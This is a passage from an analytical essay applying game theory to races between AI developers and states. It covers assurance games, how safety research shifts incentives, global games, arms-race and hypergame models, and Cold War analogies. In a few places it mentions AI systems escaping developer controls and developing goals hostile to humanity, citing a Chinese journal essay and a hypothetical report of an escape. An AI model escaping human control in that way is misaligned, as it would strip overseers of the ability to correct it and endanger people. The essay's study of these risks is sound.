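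Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on what the developers would have done otherwise. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 5% if they would have raced anyway, but rises from zero to 5% if both would have held back. The overall risk therefore rises only if mutual restraint was more than two-thirds likely before the research. If each side decided independently, each would have had to be more than 82% likely to hold back. Few observers would put the odds that high for today's developers, so in this example the research probably helps. A larger advance helps in more cases. If the risk fell from 15% to 1%, the research would do harm only if mutual restraint had been more than 93% likely.

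The outlook is worse if developers overrate their progress, because they then base their choices on a lower risk than the one they face. If research lowers the actual risk from 15% to 12% but developers believe it has fallen to 5%, the research increases the overall chance of disaster whenever mutual restraint was more than 20% likely beforehand.

Safety research is a greater threat to a complete halt than to slow, shared development. As we saw, slow, shared development keeps the race an assurance game at lower levels of risk than a halt does, and it needs the research in any case.

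In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar effect in a model with many periods. Two states compete to deploy a dangerous technology, and one starts with more knowledge than the other. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. States that wait may learn more, and deployment is perfectly safe at the highest level of knowledge. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by an amount called enmity, which is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

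In their low-enmity example, losing lowers a state's payoff by 0.3, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a risk below about 17%, both states deploy it at once. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. Their equations imply that the overall chance of disaster is about 17% when the powerful version carries a 16% risk, but only about 4% when it carries a 21% risk. These figures assume that the states coordinate on the safest equilibrium available, so they may make caution look easier than it is.

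People take more chances when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues find that this effect matters less between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. They suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making the less powerful versions safer.

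Following that advice can increase the risk of catastrophe in the two-developer model. Suppose only one developer has the method that cuts its risk from 15% to 5%. It races, and its rival's best reply is still to race. If each is equally likely to win, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and sharing the method would halve it to 5%. Keeping a safety result private makes sense only if it might preserve restraint, which it can no longer do once one developer has started to race because of the result.

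### What developers know about each other's progress

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016) that some kinds of knowledge make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a level of capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, the AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

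A team's own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus enmity. When μ is low, a team can overtake almost anyone by cutting safety. When μ is high, skill usually decides the race. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
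| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then has an even chance of being ahead, so it has a lot to lose by cutting safety. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones risk cutting safety. If they also know each other's, any two with similar capability cut safety to stay in front, however capable both are. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to the safest case, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build, or therefore how capable they were of building it. Developers become less uncertain about this as the field advances.

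In their model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up for two states but let the state that is behind win sometimes. A quantity they call decisiveness sets how much a lead matters. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 77% of the time when it is 6.

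Ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge, but openness about both sides' capabilities can now be better than secrecy. In the main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, openness is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Openness leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part and a state gains little by cutting corners even in a close race, so openness does more good than harm.

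The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as uncertainty about the technology falls, and they warned that hype about rapid progress could encourage corner-cutting. They cited a survey estimate of a 50% chance that AI would surpass people at all job tasks by 2060, but Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect artificial general intelligence within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. If developers now see a clear path to more capable systems, publishing how close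 they are to each other may do more harm than it would have a few years ago.

Neither model covers what happens when developers learn more about how hard alignment is, because in both everyone already agrees on how much danger a given cut in safety brings. In the 10% example, both sides would have a reason to hold back if good evidence showed that the true risk was 30%, but not if it showed 5%. Information about danger is also difficult to separate from information about capability. A report that an AI system has escaped its developer's controls is evidence of danger, but rivals may also learn from it how capable the system is.

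### What people say the risk is

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk, based on surveys in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5%. But in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome nearly as bad as human extinction, or worse. In a model where the race changes from one game to another at a 10% risk, researchers are therefore split fairly evenly over which game it is.

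Individual estimates go far higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers are among the most pessimistic in the field, says that building such AI this decade would be an unprecedented catastrophe.

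Company heads have been less exact. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is not zero. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in an essay that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align advanced systems, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm* (Guancha, 2026).

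Official Chinese writing has begun to describe the same danger. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

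According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. In February, *Superintelligence development* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, had gone further, arguing that it was better to slow down a little and lay a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible situation. Neither the essay nor the article gives a probability.

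### Which beliefs guide action

A developer can believe its own warnings of extinction and still build AI as fast as possible. The worried developer in the first example puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and races because its rival does. A developer may also think its own system would be safer than anyone else's. If it puts the risk at 10% should it win and 30% should its rival win, then joining the race with an even chance of winning lowers its estimate of the risk from 30% to 20%. Every developer can reason this way, but they can't all be right that their own system would be the safest.

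Warnings are also weak evidence that a developer is afraid. Aumann's objection to promises applies to them, since a racing developer has a reason to call the race dangerous whatever it believes. A warning is stronger evidence to a rival if it could hurt the speaker, for example by inviting regulation of the speaker's own products.

Public conduct in the United States and China is consistent with more than one belief about how hard alignment is. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave little detail. Three months earlier, as Rendall and colleagues note, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for policies that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers preparing for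 some of the dangers that American researchers warn about. Yet the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, according to jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect human-level AI but not superintelligence.

Company leaders who don't expect superintelligence will see little risk of losing control of it, but also no decisive advantage in building it first. They might race for ordinary commercial reasons, and if they came to expect superintelligence, they might either race harder or become more willing to cooperate.

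## How small doubts about the other side's doubts can undo restraint

Two developers may agree almost exactly about how dangerous a race is and still fail to hold back, because each is unsure what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on. Game theorists call this higher-order uncertainty. Most of the models so far leave it out by making the danger common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

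In the last section's model, mutual restraint means that nobody builds the system. With the same payoffs, racing is dominant when the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, and restraint becomes risk dominant at about 18%. Between those figures, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but small doubts can destroy it.

### Messages that never settle the matter

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that even many confirmed messages can fail to create common knowledge. In an AI version of its example, the danger is either 5%, which makes racing dominant, or 15%, which makes restraint worthwhile for a developer that is at least 63% sure its rival will also show restraint. The lower figure has a 51% probability, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

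Only one developer, the informed one, learns which figure is right. If it is 15%, the informed developer's computer automatically sends a message to the rival. The rival's computer automatically confirms receipt, the informed developer's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of going astray, and the exchange ends when one does. The computers send about 100 messages on average, and each developer sees how many its own computer has sent. They then choose:

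- An informed developer whose computer has sent nothing knows that the danger is 5%, so it races.
- A rival that has received nothing is 99% sure that the danger is 5%, so it races.
- An informed developer whose computer has sent one message and received no reply knows that the danger is 15%. Either its message went astray or the confirmation did. The message is slightly more likely to be the one that failed, because the rival's computer sends a confirmation only if the message arrives. The chance that the rival has heard anything is therefore just under 50%. The informed developer needs 63%, so it races.
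- A rival whose computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more faces the same odds about whether that confirmation arrived, so it races too.

The same reasoning applies after two, ten or a hundred messages, so both developers always race. If the 15% danger were common knowledge, they could both hold back.

The result depends on how much trust restraint requires. At a danger of 30%, the informed developer would need only 26% trust, so a chance of almost 50% would be enough and the chain would break at the third step. The result also depends on the confirmations. If the informed developer sent a single message and expected no reply, it would be 99% sure that the rival had received it, and both could restrain. According to *Faulty Communication*, the problem remains with more realistic timing, and with more than two players if they meet publicly but never all at once.

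### Two developers with slightly different estimates

Developers are more likely to differ slightly in their estimates than to lose messages. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied "global games", in which chance selects the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. Suppose each developer privately estimates the chance of catastrophe, with a typical error (standard deviation) of one percentage point. Each starts with no reason to expect one figure rather than another, then acts on its own estimate.

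A developer whose estimate is below 10% races whatever it expects its rival to do. If a developer's estimate is 11% and both developers know this figure to be right, it restrains itself if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will do the same. But when both estimates contain errors, there is a 24% chance that the rival's estimate is below 10% and the rival will race. The developer can then be at most 76% sure that its rival will restrain itself, which is less than the 90% it needs, so it races.

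This holds for every estimate below about 11.5%. A developer at 12% can work this out, and must now worry about a rival anywhere below 11.5%, so it races as well. Each round of reasoning raises the level below which developers race:

| Round of reasoning | Developers race if their estimate is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 13.4% |
| 5 | 14.0% |
| 10 | 16.1% |
| No limit | 18.2% |

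The spread stops at 18.2% because a developer at that boundary thinks its rival is equally likely to be on either side. From that point on, a 50% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make restraint the better choice, which is what it means for restraint to be risk dominant.

More accurate estimates do not help. With a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, the second round raises the boundary only to about 10.3%, but further rounds still raise it to 18.2%. Suppose both developers then estimate the danger at 16%. They still race because 16% is below the boundary, even though each is at least 99% sure that the danger exceeds 12%, at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure of this, and so on through 12 layers.

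The chain can start only if a developer might face a rival for whom racing is dominant. If it were common knowledge that neither developer's estimate of the risk could be below 10%, neither would have to fear such a rival. But researchers are split fairly evenly over whether the risk reaches 10%, so a developer can't rule one out.

A known bias on one side also affects the other. *Resilience of Defense Alliances* (Vranceanu and Colson, 2026) models two allies, one of which systematically misperceives what is at stake, and finds that this bias can undermine their coordination. Something similar happens here if everyone knows that one developer's estimates run five points too low. If errors are otherwise very small, its unbiased rival should show restraint only above about 21%, because below that level it can't count on the biased developer to do the same.

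### When restraint is guaranteed

Above 18.2%, restraint is possible in this model but not certain. Unless disaster is certain, a developer that expects its rival to race at every level of danger does better to race too, because restraint would mean certain defeat. Since no level of danger makes restraint dominant, developers cannot start from a level where restraint is assured and reason down to lower ones.

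The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues has such a level. Between evenly matched states in the earlier example, racing is dominant when a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and pausing is dominant when it is more than 8.9 times as bad. If each state has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of this ratio, fear that the rival will race leads states with estimates further and further above 1.6 to race, and confidence that the rival will pause leads states with estimates further and further below 8.9 to pause. The two ranges meet at about 2.9, where pausing becomes risk dominant. In the only equilibrium, states race if their estimate is below 2.9 and pause if it is above.

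Whether a second racer adds to the danger therefore matters more than it first appeared, because it determines whether there is any level of danger at which restraint is a safe choice against a racer. If such a level exists, it can help keep developers from racing even when they never expect the danger to get that high.

Even then, large errors sometimes leave one developer restraining alone. Suppose each developer restrains whenever it estimates the danger at more than 18.2%, the true danger is 22%, and the typical error is five percentage points. Each developer then has a 78% chance of restraining. Both restrain about 60% of the time, but about 35% of the time only one does.

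### Public findings and private briefings

The developers could try to remove their doubts by telling each other their estimates. According to *Global Games*, Morris and Shin's (2000) survey of this theory, such an exchange can be honest if a player who intends to stay out of a joint venture gains nothing when the other player joins. But a racing developer gains when its rival holds back, so its warnings are weak evidence, as we saw.

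An outside body that neither developer controls might do better. Suppose its assessment of the danger has a typical error of three points, while each developer's own estimate still has an error of one point. If it briefs the developers separately, and each briefing has its own error, their estimates improve a little. But each developer still thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so the boundary stays at 18.2%.

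If the body instead publishes a single figure of 20%, the equations in Morris and Shin's survey imply that restraint becomes possible for any developer with an estimate above about 13.9%. For example, a developer that combines this figure with its own evidence and arrives at 16% needs to be 58% sure that its rival will hold back. The rival has read the same report, which pulls its estimate towards 20% too, so there is a 63% chance that the rival's estimate is higher than 16%. Each developer learns little about the danger from the published figure, but a good deal about the other developer's likely estimate.

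Publishing a risk estimate can also do harm. If the published figure is 16%, a developer whose own estimate is 20% must be at least 44% confident that its rival will hold back, but it sees only a 37% chance that the rival's estimate is at least as high as its own. In this example, mutual restraint fails at every estimate, including those at which private briefings would have allowed it. A reassuring official report could therefore start a race between developers who each privately thought the danger was high enough to justify holding back.

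A very accurate public report restores something close to common knowledge, so both equilibria return. Morris and Shin show that there is only one equilibrium if private information is precise enough relative to public information. If developers instead rely mainly on a public report that puts the danger at 15%, restraint becomes possible, but they may still both race, depending on what they expect of each other.

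Advertising offers some indirect evidence for the power of publicity. Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's study of the Super Bowl, the American football final, where advertisers pay an unusually high price per viewer. Chwe found that the companies paying this premium sold goods that people want partly because others buy them, such as computers and beer, rather than goods like batteries. Super Bowl viewers know that millions of others have seen the same advertisement. But consumers choosing a computer aren't trying to outwit each other, so publicity may have a weaker effect between rivals who suspect that a report is slanted.

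### How a rare hostile rival spreads fear

Developers may also be unsure of each other's motives, even if they agree completely about the danger. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, based a model of this on an example by Thomas Schelling. An armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

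In the model, two countries decide at the same time whether to arm. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. If neither arms, each gets zero. A country that stays unarmed against an armed rival suffers a large loss, and one that arms alone makes a small gain. A country whose cost is below this gain is hostile, meaning it arms whatever it expects the other to do.

Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 9, the loss is 10 and the gain is 0.09. Each country then has a 1% chance of being hostile, and there is a 98% chance that both countries would most prefer that neither arms. But a country with a cost of 0.15 will arm too, because the 1% chance of losing 10, added to the likely gain of 0.09, outweighs its cost. Including such countries raises the chance that a rival arms to 2.1%. Countries with slightly higher costs then arm as well, which raises the chance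 to 3.3%, then to 4.6%, and after about 25 steps every country arms.

Fear spreads to every country if each country's cost is no greater than the loss multiplied by the chance of meeting a rival with a lower cost. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. If 1% of countries were hostile and all the others had costs above 1, the spread would stop at once, because the expected loss from meeting one of that 1% is only about 0.19. So an arms race starts only if, besides a few hostile countries, there are some that are nearly hostile, others slightly less so, and so on.

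In this model, the countries' costs are independent and might reflect a leader's love of prestige or the demands of domestic supporters, so the two sides need not be estimating a shared danger. AI developers are probably uncertain about both shared dangers and each other's private motives. But fear cannot spread if one side's preferences are common knowledge. If one developer's reasons to hold back were obvious to everyone, mutual restraint could therefore survive even if its rival's motives stayed unclear.

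### What talk can repair

Aumann's objection applies here because every country wants the other to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race would still be certain if each country were supposed to announce whether it was tough or peaceful. But they also found a less obvious arrangement in which talk can prevent an arms race.

Each country announces that it is a "hawk" or a "dove". Normal countries, which have high costs of arming, say "dove". So do very tough ones, including all the hostile countries, because they want to catch the other side unarmed. Only fairly tough countries say "hawk", because they care most about doing the same as the rival and saying "hawk" guarantees this. If both countries say "hawk", both stay unarmed. If only one does, both arm. If both say "dove", normal countries stay unarmed and very tough ones arm.

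The arrangement works because it removes the fairly tough countries from the group that says "dove", so fear can no longer spread step by step from the very tough countries to the normal ones. With the numbers above, 77% of countries are normal, 4% fairly tough and 19% very tough. An arms race, which was certain without talk, now happens about 11% of the time. Neither side arms in about 59% of cases, and in about 30% one side arms while the other trusts it. If only one country in a thousand is hostile, neither side arms in about 82% of cases.

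So talk can restore restraint, but some peaceful countries still get cheated. Baliga and Sjöström argue that talk cannot prevent this, because a hostile country will never admit that it is hostile. They compare Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect, to the very tough countries that pose as doves. By contrast, they suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests.

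This arrangement is also only one of several equilibria. In another, the two sides ignore each other's messages, and an arms race is again certain. It is hard to imagine rivals settling on a code in which two hawks reassure each other by saying "hawk", so the result is more useful as evidence that talk can convey information than as a guide to what negotiators should say.

### Why the fear of being caught out matters

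An attacker may want to exploit a peaceful rival, or may fear that the rival is about to attack. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) calls these the predatory and preemptive motives. In the notation for AI races, the predatory motive is T − R and the preemptive motive is P − S.

In their model, two groups choose each period between peace and a surprise attack, and the first attack ends the peace permanently. If the value of peace is common knowledge, peace can last whenever the predatory motive is negative. But if each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of that value, the preemptive motive also matters, however small the errors. When the groups are equally strong, peace can then last only if R − T exceeds P − S, where R is the value of permanent peace. This is again the condition for risk dominance. Constant attack remains an equilibrium,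 as constant racing does in the simple AI model.

The two motives can move in opposite directions as weapons become more destructive. In this illustration, lasting peace is always worth 100:

| Weapons | Attack first | Both attack | Be attacked first | R − T | P − S | Can peace survive small doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 90 | 40 | 35 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Guns | 80 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 | No |
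| Nuclear | 5 | 2 | 0 | 95 | 2 | Yes |

With common knowledge, every increase in destructive power makes an attack less tempting and so makes peace easier to keep. But when there are small doubts, guns undermine peace because they hurt a group taken by surprise much more than one that strikes first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have prevented direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa.

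If more capable AI makes a race more dangerous for everyone but leaves a developer that held back helpless, it may make restraint harder, as guns can, even though winning is worth less. If the danger is so great that losing the race hardly makes things worse, more capable AI makes restraint easier, as nuclear weapons can.

Unequal strength can help keep the peace for the same reason. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one, so both have less reason to strike first. The weaker group must still be able to do enough damage to deter an attack. Outside intervention, even if late, can also help by limiting the losses of the group that is attacked first. But when the value of peace is common knowledge, a promise of late intervention does only harm, because it makes war less damaging for an attacker.

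### What people do with private and public information

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups that knew the payoffs exactly with groups whose members had private estimates of them. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the set-up. The experiment involved 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions of 15 people. In each decision, a player could take a safe payment of 20 or 50, or choose a risky option that paid between 10 and 90 if enough others chose it too, and nothing otherwise. The higher the possible payment, the fewer players had to choose the risky option. In most sessions, a payment of 40 required ten of the 15.

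The risky option corresponds to restraint, since it pays only if others also choose it. Players took the risk when the possible payment was above some level and played safe below it, whether they had exact information or private estimates. Heinemann and colleagues found that behaviour was no harder to predict with exact information, although in theory the game then has many equilibria, compared with only one under private estimates. Groups with exact information took the risk somewhat more often than the global-game solution predicts. Groups with private estimates behaved closer to that solution and earned less.

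Shared information therefore helped, but much less than theory would suggest, given that it predicts two equilibria when information is common and only one when it is private. An experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter, which Heinemann and colleagues summarise, found no significant difference between the two conditions. Players settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium in both.

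Public signals can influence people even when they contain no information about the payoffs. In a coordination experiment by Fehr and Heinemann, conspicuous random signals moved players away from the risk-dominant equilibrium. Private signals had the same effect when they were similar enough across players, although in theory they should have had none. A public event that gives no information about the danger of AI might likewise change what developers expect of each other.

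### Whether anyone reasons this far

Governments are unlikely to work through ten rounds of reasoning about a rival's estimates. If developers stop after fewer rounds, restraint may survive at lower levels of danger. A developer that assumes its rival will race only when racing is dominant should race when the danger is below 11.5%, and one that reasons a single round further should race when it is below 12.6%. Both thresholds are well below 18.2%.

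But this assumes that developers begin by trusting each other. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats restraint and racing as equally likely, arrives at 18.2% in a single step, and further reasoning doesn't change its answer. Morris and Shin defend the theory by pointing out that a player who follows a simple rule for dealing with ignorance behaves just like one who reasons without limit. The objection from limited reasoning is therefore weaker when developers start with less trust in each other.

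The risk-dominant equilibrium survives whatever pattern the small errors follow when there are two players and two choices. With more players or choices, one outcome still survives under fairly general conditions, but *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* shows that fine details of the errors may determine which. Morris and Shin cite an example with only two players and four actions. Real developers choose among many speeds, so the 18.2% boundary may not apply to them even if everything else in the model is right.

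AI developers also share much of their evidence, so their information is not entirely private. In later lecture slides titled *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) list the criticism that markets produce public information, such as prices, which can bring back several equilibria. They also ask what arguments about the relative precision of signals can settle if nobody knows what the signals are in real life. Nobody has measured how much AI developers' judgement of the danger depends on their shared evidence.

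## When rivals believe they are playing different games

In the last section's models, two sides are unsure of each other's estimates or motives, but they agree on what the possibilities are. Real governments may not agree even on that. Each may be confident about what the other wants, and both may be wrong. If two sides each rank mutual restraint first but believe the other ranks winning first, they will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that its belief was right.

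### What a hypergame is

The operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced the word "hypergame" in *Toward a Theory of Hypergames* (1977) for a conflict in which each player acts on its own version of the game. With two players, A and B, A's version contains:

- the options A thinks it has
- the options A thinks B has
- A's own ranking of the outcomes
- the ranking A believes B has

B has its own version with the same four parts. The hypergame is the pair of versions, H = {G_A, G_B}. Each player makes the choice that is best in its own version, but the result depends on both choices, so a player can end up with an outcome that its version doesn't contain. Players may also disagree about how many players there are, according to *hypergames 101*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong.

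A hypergame differs from a game of ordinary incomplete information, in which the players are unsure of some facts but agree on what the possibilities are. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, neither country knows the other's cost of arming, but both know the range of possible costs and how likely each one is. In a hypergame, a player can be certain of something false, or fail to imagine an option that its rival is about to use. The distinction isn't sharp, because an ordinary model can represent a confident false belief by giving the players different starting probabilities, though it is harder to represent an option that one player has never thought of.

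*Complex Strategic Analysis* (1979), by Bennett and Malcolm Dando, uses the method to study the fall of France. In the French version of the game, Germany could attack the fortified Maginot Line on the border or come through Belgium, as it had in 1914. The fortifications could hold with fewer mobile troops, so France had good reason to send its best troops into Belgium. The German version included a third route, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, which French commanders thought too difficult for a large armoured force. German troops crossed the Meuse at Sedan three days after the offensive began and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

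On this reading, the French commanders chose sensibly for the game they believed they were playing, but they were wrong about the game. An analyst who knows how a battle ended can usually construct a game in which the loser's choice made sense, so the study is a useful illustration of the method but a weak test of it. In *Aristotle's fallacy*, Giesen and Bennett (1979) tried to validate some of the theory's predictions with a case from the oil-shipping business.

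### Two rivals who both prefer restraint

France overlooked an option. In an AI race, both sides may know all the options and be wrong about each other's preferences. Suppose two states have the payoffs of the first section's assurance game, with R = 5, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 2. Each knows its own payoffs but believes that its rival values mutual restraint at only 3, less than the 4 it would get by racing alone. Each state then sees this game, with its own payoff first:

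| The game as each state sees it | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 5, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state believes that its rival does better by racing whatever the other side does. Each would prefer mutual restraint but expects its rival to race, so it races too and gets 2 points instead of the 0 it would get by restraining alone. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium of the game each state believes it is playing, but mutual restraint is also an equilibrium of the game they are actually in. Because they are mistaken about each other, each state gets 3 points less than it would under mutual restraint.

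Each state then watches its rival race, as it predicted. How much should it learn from this? Let h be the probability it gave beforehand to the rival ranking winning first, and f the chance that a rival who ranks restraint first would race anyway, out of fear. After seeing the rival race, the probability that the rival ranks winning first becomes

h / (h + (1 − h)f).

If a fearful rival would certainly race, f is 1 and the probability stays at h, so the state should learn nothing from seeing it race. But a state that knows it is peaceful may assume that its rival knows this too and has nothing to fear, and so set f far too low. Jervis described this mistake in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders who are sure of their own good intentions tend to read a frightened response as an aggressive one.

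Suppose a state puts the probability that its rival ranks winning first, h, at 10%, and the probability that a peaceful rival would race, f, also at 10%. It then expects restraint with a probability of 81%, which is above the trust threshold of 67%, so it restrains. If the rival then speeds up for some reason of its own, the state raises h to 53%. The expected chance of restraint falls to 43%, and the state begins to race. If it counts each further year of the rival's racing as new evidence, h rises to 92% after the second year and 99% after the third. If f were 1, meaning that the state expected even a peaceful rival to race, h would stay at 10%.

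A state that misreads its rival in this way may also choose the wrong remedy. If it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance will seem pointless, so it will focus on penalties or slowing the rival down. A rival that already feared an attempt to dominate it will see those measures as confirmation.

### Why larger gains may go unnoticed

The argument from abundance works by raising R, the payoff to each state when both show restraint. Suppose AI's benefits raise R from 5 to 50 for both states, and each sees this for itself. A state that is certain its rival ranks winning first still does best by racing, because it expects the rival to race, and restraint is then worth 0 while racing is worth 2. The extra 45 points don't affect this choice because a state receives them only if both show restraint.

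A state with some doubt is in a better position. Let g be the probability it gives to the rival also seeing the gains, and suppose that such a rival would restrain half the time, while any other would race. Restraint is worthwhile if g/2 is above the trust threshold:

| Value of mutual restraint (R) | Trust threshold | Lowest g at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | None |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
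| 20 | 11% | 22% |
| 50 | 4% | 8% |

Very large gains from cooperation can lead each state to cooperate even when it strongly suspects that the other has not noticed those gains, but only if it thinks the other might have.

Learning the rival's true preferences isn't always enough either. Suppose each government's spies obtain proof that the other government ranks restraint first, but neither government knows about the other's discovery. Each assumes the other still thinks it is bent on winning, so it expects the other to race out of fear, and races too. Each government has to learn the other's preference for restraint and also that the other knows it prefers restraint too. Even then, they are only back in the assurance game, with the doubts about each other's doubts that the last section described.

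As with findings about the danger, it therefore helps to demonstrate the gains from sharing in public rather than in private briefings.

### Trusting a rival that prefers to win

A state can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose it has the assurance payoffs and believes its rival does too, but the rival values mutual restraint at 3 and winning alone at 4. If the first state trusts its rival and restrains itself, the rival races, and the first state gets 0 when it could have had 2 by racing. If being left behind means domination and S is −7 instead of 0, the first state loses 9 by its mistake.

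Misplaced trust is also easier to discover than misplaced suspicion. A state learns that it was wrong to trust its rival once the rival's racing becomes visible, but it can remain wrongly suspicious for decades because it never offers the restraint that would test its suspicion. This favours an occasional experiment with trust, provided that the state can recover from a bad result. It might not be able to recover in a race that the first superintelligence would end.

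Sceptics of arms control think that the United States has already tried restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021), an American think tank, argues that American inaction has not led opponents to hold back and has sometimes encouraged them to build more. It cites Russia's failure to match American restraint on nuclear testing, and assurances in the 1960s and 1970s that the Soviet Union would stop deploying missiles if the United States did without missile defences.

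These cases are evidence against the idea that one side's restraint reliably leads the other to show restraint, but they are weaker evidence about what Moscow wanted. A government that preferred to win would ignore American restraint, but so would one that expected the restraint to be temporary or thought the Americans were ahead in some other way.

### American and Soviet views of the nuclear arms race

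The psychologist Scott Plous argued that the United States and the Soviet Union each most wanted mutual disarmament but believed that the other most wanted to be the only one armed. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he used survey data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, along with a review of both countries' political declarations. He concluded that the nuclear arms race might be a "perceptual dilemma", in which the players see different payoffs and neither sees them correctly, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both see the same payoffs.

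Plous returned to the question after the Cold War in *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* (1993).

The 1985 evidence is weaker for the Soviet side, because Plous had to rely on substitutes for Soviet leaders. In a survey of Australian federal parliamentarians, a chamber of commerce, and army and peace groups, respondents more often described the superpowers' relationship as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma. This suggests that Plous's result may depend on who answers the questions. It doesn't refute him, because the respondents were judging two foreign governments, and observers are likely to misread a perceptual dilemma.

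An experiment avoids part of the problem because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, a second paper with the same main title, Plous (1987) placed some participants in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma. Some participants faced an opponent that used a matching strategy throughout, while others faced one that cooperated unconditionally at first and then started matching.

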